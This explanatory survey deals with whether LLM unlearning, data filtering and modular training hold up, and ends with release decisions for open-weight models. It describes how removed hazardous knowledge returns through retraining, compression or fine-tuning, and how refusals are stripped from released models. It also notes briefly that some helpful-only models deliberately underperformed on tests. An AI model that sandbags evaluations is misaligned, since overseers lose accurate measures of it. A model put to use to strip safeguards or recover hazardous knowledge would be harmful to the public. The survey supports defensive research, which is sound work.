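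Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, but retraining gives an estimate. Suppose a model knows when each of 100 lighthouses was built. A developer unlearns all 100 dates, and the model's score on four-option questions falls to 25%. An evaluator then retrains the model on 80 of the dates and asks about the other 20. The retraining cannot teach those 20, because one lighthouse's date gives no clue about another's. If unlearning had removed them, the model should get about 5 right by guessing, so if it gets 16 right, the dates must still have been in the weights.

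The evaluator also gives the original model the same retraining, to allow for any effect it has on test-taking. If the original then gets 18 right, the share recovered is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}} = \frac{16/20}{18/20} = 89\%$$

Complete removal would give 5/18, or 28%, because guessing still earns some points.

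Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

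For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The pair also tested the unlearned Zephyr model that the WMDP team released, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining largely restored the erased years.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people, then tried to remove this knowledge. Recovery remained high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, and that these are easier to reverse. Some popular unlearning tests also begin by teaching a model invented facts, so they may make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

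The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge has been removed. If a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. To check, the researchers built a model that hid the birth years of some people but not others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding, at least in that artificial case. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

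### Neurons that learn to hide

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the reason that facts return. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a particular answer y to a question x by multiplying the neuron's activity by the effect of a small change in that activity:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here h_i is the activity of neuron i, and P(y | x) is the probability of the answer. The neuron supports the answer if A_i is positive and works against it if A_i is negative.

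Unlearning can make an answer less likely by weakening the neurons that support it or by strengthening the neurons that oppose it. Only the first removes knowledge. Researchers found that common methods, including RMU, mostly strengthened the opposing neurons and left much of the support in place. Later training that disturbs the opposing neurons can make the answer likely again.

One study tested unlearning on facts about celebrities, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion weights. After unlearning, accuracy on the erased facts was zero. Retraining the Llama model on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the rest to 53% when the unlearning method was RMU and 68% when it was gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset restored 14% and 17%, respectively.

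Yang and colleagues then added a penalty that stops the opposing neurons from growing stronger during unlearning. Retraining on a tenth of the facts now restored only 15% in the Llama model and 5% in the Qwen model. Retraining on the ordinary instructions restored 13% in the Llama model, barely better than the result for RMU. Several of the percentages match fractions such as 10/19 and 4/27, which suggests the tests had a few dozen questions. Guessing could also explain some of the smaller recoveries, because the researchers stopped the unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, about what random choice would give.

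### Erased knowledge in compressed models

Knowledge can also return without retraining. To save memory, companies and users often compress a model before running it by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 if each weight is stored in 4 bits). Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this rounding can undo unlearning by erasing the tiny changes that unlearning spreads over billions of weights.

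In Llama-3.1 8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring values that the compressed model can store is about 0.00084, while strong gradient-based unlearning changes a typical weight by about 0.000001. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.01000 and 0.01084, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.010200 to 0.010201. Both numbers round to 0.01000, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Only about one weight in 840 would be close enough to the midpoint between two values to round differently.

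The researchers cite an earlier study that found recovery of up to 83% after 4-bit compression. They found much less in their own tests, where models treated with gradient-based methods regained about 5 to 7 percentage points on WMDP's biology questions. Most of the methods whose effect survived compression had little effect to begin with, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across 94 experiments. The tests did not include RMU, whose changes are concentrated in three layers and may be large enough to survive compression.

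MANSU finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, changes only about 3% of the model's weights, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. After compression, accuracy on the unwanted questions fell by another 4 points. Evaluators should still test the compressed model that people will use, since a score from the full version may be too favourable.

### Methods meant to make erasure last

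Developers can plan for the accidental effects of rounding, but deliberate retraining is harder to withstand. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning soon switches off the parts of a model that hold the unwanted knowledge. Training can change only parts that affect the output, so it cannot erase anything more from parts that are switched off.

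MUDMAN therefore makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on the unwanted material, which should switch those parts back on. It works out on the copy which changes would erase the knowledge, then applies them to the original. It also discards any change that would harm other abilities. If g_u is the change to a weight that unlearning calls for, and g_r is the change that would help the model predict ordinary text, MUDMAN applies

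$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally, it rescales the changes so that they do not fade as unlearning proceeds.

The researchers tested MUDMAN by trying to erase programming skill and biological knowledge from three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. After a fixed amount of retraining, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Most of the gain came from discarding harmful changes. However, the comparison used a version of TAR without its usual first step, and the team had not run Deeb and Roger's test. MUDMAN made relearning harder, but it is unclear how much knowledge it removed.

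Resistance to retraining can also be a sign of damage. A model that has become bad at learning anything will be slow to relearn erased facts, but it will also be useless to a developer who wants to fine-tune it for ordinary work. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, attribute this damage to the way earlier methods protect a model's other abilities. These methods compare the model with an earlier version of itself. When they do this after a simulated round of retraining, they penalise everything the model has just learned, including what is useful.

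Their remedy, update-matched unlearning, gives the same retraining to both sides of the comparison. Let θ₀ be the model after ordinary unlearning, θ_φ the version that the method is strengthening, and Δ the change in weights from a simulated attempt to relearn the facts. The method minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_\phi + \Delta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0 + \Delta} \,\|\, p_{\theta_\phi + \Delta}\big)$$

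The first term keeps the unwanted facts suppressed even after the relearning attempt. The second compares the two models' predictions on other text. Both models have received Δ, so its effect on these predictions cancels out, and the term penalises only the side effects of the defence.

Adding this defence to four existing methods, including RMU, lowered recovery by 30.4 points on average after retraining on erased facts, and by 9.9 points after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the researchers left Δ out of the reference model, the erased facts stayed almost as well suppressed, but the model became worse at new tasks than it had been before the defence. The two versions would have scored about the same on a test that measured only relearning.

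These results concern facts about celebrities and invented authors. The models learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way was easier to erase. It is not yet known whether the method would work as well on a broad subject such as virology.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

All of these methods edit the weights that originally held the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether such editing could work under ideal conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The oracle was the best possible target for unlearning because it had never seen the Korean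 text.

When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the edited bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which had also imitated the oracle but started from random weights, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. Two models with almost the same outputs can therefore hold very different knowledge in their weights. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

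This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. A developer first suppresses the knowledge with an existing method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model never receives the old weights, so it can learn only what the unlearned model still shows in its predictions, and the suppressed knowledge isn't passed on. In some of the experiments, the fresh model relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model that had never been taught it.

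How well distillation protects against relearning depends on how well the unlearning step before it works. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain. Distillation after RMU gave less protection against relearning than distillation after the other method.

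Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It replaces the unlearned weights θ with

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and gains a little noise. The damaged model then imitates the unlearned one until it has recovered at least 95% of the wanted ability. A higher α destroys more of the masked knowledge but makes the repair longer.

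At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text. If the same 60–80% held for Olmo 3's 47 days of training before fine-tuning, UNDO would take four to five weeks. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would need much less extra compute, because it would only have to apply unlearning to the large model first.

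The strongest results come from models with 100 million weights and from skills that are easy to separate. Korean made up half of the training text and is very different from English, whereas dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology. A more realistic test used WMDP and Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5 points, and other methods offered a similar balance between protection and lost ability. Lee's team suspects that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would close the gap in a large model, and if a much longer one is needed, a developer might do better to filter the text before pretraining, which is the standard Lee's team used to judge UNDO.

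## Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training text before training begins. The finished model has no old knowledge to mask, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must teach it from scratch. It is hard to find the material among hundreds of millions of documents without discarding too much of the ordinary science around it.

### A word list for 400 million documents

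In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering to keep the biology that WMDP covers out of the training data. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a midtraining stage with many scientific papers and instructions.

To build the filter, they had a language model read 15,231 papers on the sensitive topics and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from pretraining and 9.36% from midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

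In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The team preferred removing too much to missing something. Filtering also took little compute, because a program can look up words far faster than a model can process text. Even the most compute-intensive version, with the classifier at both stages, added only 0.83% to the compute used for training.

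| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP tests. The first test leaves out questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, the evaluator never shows the model the options together and instead checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability.

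The strong filter brought the score down to chance when the options were hidden, but removed only about two fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they were shown. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. To check that the filtered models weren't scoring lower simply because they were unused to the format, O'Brien's team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed at about ten.

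### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then adversarially fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the sensitive topics. For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal state on unwanted text. The two approaches did about equally well on WMDP before the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to the fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards.

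The difference between the two methods was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its score on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text contained little of that biology, so circuit breaking must have only masked the knowledge, while filtering had prevented the model from learning it.

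"Resistance" here means resistance to a small amount of retraining. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, whereas pretraining took about 15,600. The retraining text was 0.06% as long as the pretraining text. The experiment shows that restoring the knowledge takes more compute than removing refusals, but a well-funded group could train for much longer. The researchers also acknowledge that a stronger method might recover more knowledge from the same models.

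Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstract in this way. But no defence or combination of defences held up when the model was both retrained and given relevant text in the prompt.

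How much this matters depends on who supplies the text. A person who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help, as O'Brien's team points out, so the model adds less. A company that controls access to its model might even find the weakness useful, because it could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for approved researchers.

The researchers also tried training the models on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers for use in midtraining, either adding errors that a layperson would miss or radically changing the content. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not form a coherent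 false account that a model might learn.

All of these results come from models that scored about 45% on MMLU and had no instruction tuning or training in extended reasoning.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford argue that a whole document is too large a unit to filter. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages with occasional French phrases, which shows that a model can learn from fragments of documents about something else. Removing every document that contains an unwanted fragment would also remove a lot of harmless text, but keeping those documents leaves the fragments in the training data.

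They therefore filtered single tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, the closest field. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Wang's team used to find characters inside GPT-4o. It supplied about 600 components that respond to medical themes. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these components, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels across the whole corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

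Suppose the classifier flags the last three words of "The nurse stayed to insert the catheter". With loss masking, those words stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. Fine-tuning commonly treats the prompt the same way.

In token removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each flagged token, so the model reads "The nurse stayed to" followed by blanks. Let F be the set of flagged positions. Writing x̃ for the text with the blanks, the loss becomes

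$$L_{\text{remove}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin F} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

Loss masking keeps the context intact, but a model can learn something about medical words from their use in the text. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

To express the effect in one number, Rathi and Radford compared training costs. Let C be the compute spent on a filtered model, ℓ its loss on medical text, and C₀(ℓ) the compute that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

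$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of over 7,000, meaning it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. The models' training text grew in proportion to their size, so compute grew roughly with the square of size, and the largest model took about 870 times as much as the smallest. An ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be much smaller than any in the series. The advantage over document filtering is large enough that it would remain even if this figure were considerably wrong.

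Other tests showed effects in the same direction. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. Token filtering cut the correctness of answers to common health questions roughly tenfold. One model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to return to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model treated with RMU needed the fewest. Filtering whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. Document filtering looked far more durable in *Deep Ignorance*. The results don't contradict each other, because O'Brien's team deliberately filtered too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms, and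 the two studies measured recovery differently. Together they suggest that a document filter's durability depends heavily on how much it misses.

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Stricter filtering compensated for a poor classifier, provided that the developer could train a larger model to make up for the harmless text the filter removed.

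### Whether a model needs to see bad material

One objection to all filtering is that a model has to know bad material to handle it well. Most of the evidence comes from work on toxic language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

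Li's team pretrained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept whenever it generates text. An automatic tool scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

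| Method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pretrained on 4chan text was at first more toxic than the one pretrained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the pretraining data. Above that share, the steered models were more toxic.

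The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its internal state, so some of them must overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples reduced the entanglement. If toxicity shares a direction with informality, steering away from one also damages the other. A model trained on plenty of toxic text can represent toxicity separately, which makes it easier to suppress.

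The benefit varies widely between methods and was under two points for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering noticeably worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. When tested on 200 prompts that a search program had optimised to produce harmful output, the strongly steered models failed on 46% without 4chan text and 38.5% with it. The difference is 15 prompts, which could be chance.

Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine when they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused no more of the ordinary ones. This is evidence against the objection, but the result does not hold for filtering in general. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions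 than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had hardly learned to distinguish them.

Their explanation is that refusing medical questions is easy for a model that has never been trained on medical words, since it only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic remarks consist largely of ordinary words, so recognizing them requires understanding how the words are used. The explanation also implies that filtering makes a model worse at distinguishing medical topics from one another, and a further test confirmed this. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model like this could learn to refuse a whole subject, but probably couldn't learn to answer a student's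 question about influenza while refusing a dangerous one.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. Rudeness requires no special information, so a model that has read no abuse can still produce it, and may be worse at recognizing when it does. A laboratory protocol is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has not read them can't supply it. This account fits their tests of another team's models, which were filtered for generally harmful content and did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

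O'Brien's team offers this distinction as speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in what they measured as well as in their subject. Li's team measured how much toxic text a model produced, while Rathi and Radford measured refusals. Still, the distinction explains the results better than a general rule that bad data helps or hurts. It also suggests a workable policy of keeping abusive text, perhaps with labels, and removing technical material.

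### Specific documents and general reasoning

Even a perfect filter would fail if a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its models' weights, argues that some dangerous knowledge is hard to reconstruct. In biology, much of it consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and reagents worked. A model learns these from particular papers, and would have to guess them if it had not been trained on those papers.

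Thinking Machines also gives the counterargument that a capable model may reason its way back to what the filter removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. The chess experiment by Marosi and Antal shows how a model could recover what was filtered out, since models that had never seen a check still learned most of how to respond to one. Cybersecurity is probably closer to chess than to a list of laboratory findings, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill at reading code that developers want their models to have.

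So far, larger models have shown no sign of making up for the missing data. In addition to Rathi and Radford's results, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the missing subjects widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger model already knows this and improves by learning facts about the subject, which the filtered model can't get.

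This supports the argument about specific documents, but it is a weak test of the reply. Both studies measured scaling by how well a model predicts text, which rewards remembering details more than deriving them, and their models were far too small to reason like a leading model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip through a filter or that a search tool supplies. They add that such a model would have to do much of its thinking in writing, which would give a company's monitoring programs more text to check.

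Reasoning could also make up for missing facts without recovering them exactly. If a model can narrow a procedure down to five plausible versions, its user has five experiments to run. Filtering would mean the user needs more time, materials and skill, but the user could still obtain the knowledge.

### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Even when filtering works, it depends on accurate labels and deprives legitimate users of the knowledge too. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, but each would cost as much as the first. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the model on the material but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can later delete.

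Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer. For text labelled as unwanted, training updates only the reserved weights. For text labelled as harmless, it temporarily sets those weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. For text with no clear label, it updates all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

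This method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have learned biology from labelled text, training on an unlabelled biology page also tends to change mainly those weights, an effect Shilov's team calls absorption. If a filter misses the same page, the whole model trains on it.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for a model treated with RMU. The method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient.

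Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Beside the main block in each layer, they placed four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. If h is the input to a layer and E_i the i-th module, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\, E_i(h)$$

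where m_i is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 combinations, so a company could offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another from a single model. One training run closely matched five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the training cost.

The advantage over filtering appeared when the team removed half of the labels. The team scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the unwanted text equally well, so a lower score means more thorough removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85. Even at 0.60, a fair amount of the ability to predict that text remains, partly because general language skill helps to predict text on any subject. The relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The team does not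 know whether later training, such as preference training, would blur the separation.

These methods require pretraining a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve the same separation in an already pretrained model. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training routes hazardous text to the new experts and trains the old ones to work without them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

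The table shows the results for a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then cut | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. RMU on its own, the best of the unlearning methods they compared, started at 44.1% and rebounded to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material. REX ended far lower because hazardous knowledge learned during fine-tuning went mostly into experts that the developer would then remove.

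In the other rows, cutting out the experts lowered the score by about 20 points, and RMU lowered it by another 30. Ordinary fine-tuning then brought the cut model back to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. The same happened with a second model, Intern-S2, which scored 64.3% after cutting alone and 64.6% after RMU and fine-tuning, though a third, Gemma 4, kept more of the reduction. This suggests that, in the first two models, cutting out the experts removed the knowledge they held, while RMU only masked the rest.

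A developer releasing the weights can get the 42.8% by fine-tuning the whole model and removing the experts last. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so their fine-tuning is closer to the case that ended at 63.0%, and that case used harmless data.

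## Three releases: gpt-oss, Inkling and Claude

A developer's choice among these methods depends largely on whether the public will get the model's weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines published those of Inkling in July 2026. Both companies had to assume that someone would remove the refusals, so before release they retrained their own models to see what the models could do without them. Anthropic has kept the weights of its strongest Claude model private and sells the model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards for each.

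### gpt-oss trained for the worst case

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI first limited what the model could learn by removing hazardous material from its pretraining text, especially material on biological threats. The company did this with filters reused from an earlier model, GPT-4o. But filtering does not measure how dangerous the finished model could become in someone else's hands.

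In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

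O'Brien's team found that filtered models could still use sensitive biology when it appeared in the prompt. A model that can search the web can fetch such text, so a test without the browser could have overstated the filter's protection.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI offered only through its own services. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for extra safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the field. OpenAI reports that these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

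The comparison with o3 ties the decision to a fixed limit, because o3 is below "High" and a weaker model should be too. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models measures only what it adds to those already available, and that baseline keeps changing. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining filter, because the models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who would misuse the model, but their result is only a lower bound on what the weights can do. People can keep the weights indefinitely and apply training methods and software tools that did not exist in August 2025.

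### What Inkling added to existing models

Thinking Machines states that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open-weight models, so it fine-tuned helpful-only variants of its two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and tested them for dangerous knowledge. The variants gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offered.

The company also tested the models with their refusals in place. Its own tests measured the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

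Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI, which built the tools for measuring the gap between models with and without their safeguards, tested knowledge of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found that Inkling would meaningfully raise real-world risk, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

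Only FAR.AI's part directly concerns dangerous knowledge, and Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI also tested the helpful-only variants. The company's statement contains conclusions but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the "comparable" results were.

As Thinking Machines describes it, its fine-tuning was also less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained the variants to comply with harmful requests, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss to get better at harmful tasks. Testing a helpful-only model does not show how much capability a determined user could add, and some helpful-only models in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows study deliberately underperformed on tests.

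### A baseline that moves

Comparing each new model with those already available has a further problem, which better testing would not solve. Suppose evaluators approve any model that exceeds the most dangerous open model by no more than a small margin m. If B₀ is the level of the most dangerous open model today, the level after n more releases can be as high as

$$B_n = B_0 + n\,m$$

Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous ability, and evaluators regard a gain of 2 points as immaterial. After 15 releases, each 2 points better than the last, the best score could be 70%, even though every developer had truthfully reported no material increase.

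Setting m to zero would not prevent this, because tests are noisy. On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so evaluators could easily miss a real gain of 2 points. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might marginally raise biological capability, which would be one such step. By the time Thinking Machines assessed Inkling a year later, gpt-oss was itself one of the existing open models.

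For a single release, the comparison is still reasonable. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding Inkling would barely hinder an attacker and would deprive everyone else of a useful tool. But if every developer reasons this way in turn, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. A fixed limit like OpenAI's "High" threshold would keep a developer from following others in releasing increasingly dangerous models, but it would not restrain those other developers.

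Thinking Machines partly agrees. It says that finding a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is important but insufficient. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage of release to the next, or what should halt a release.

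### Thousands of altered copies

Counts of altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, support the assumption that someone will remove the refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models under one such label in May, up from about 600 in 2024. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), examined 8,608 repositories on the site and also found that the number of altered models was growing.

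Downloads suggest wide use but are harder to interpret. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one program for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models altered with it 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may download many models or the same model many times.

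A label also does not guarantee that a model will comply with every request or that it contains dangerous knowledge. One altered model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its creator.

The concern grows as the underlying models become more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed. Fixes for the browser flaws may already exist, but many people are slow to install them.

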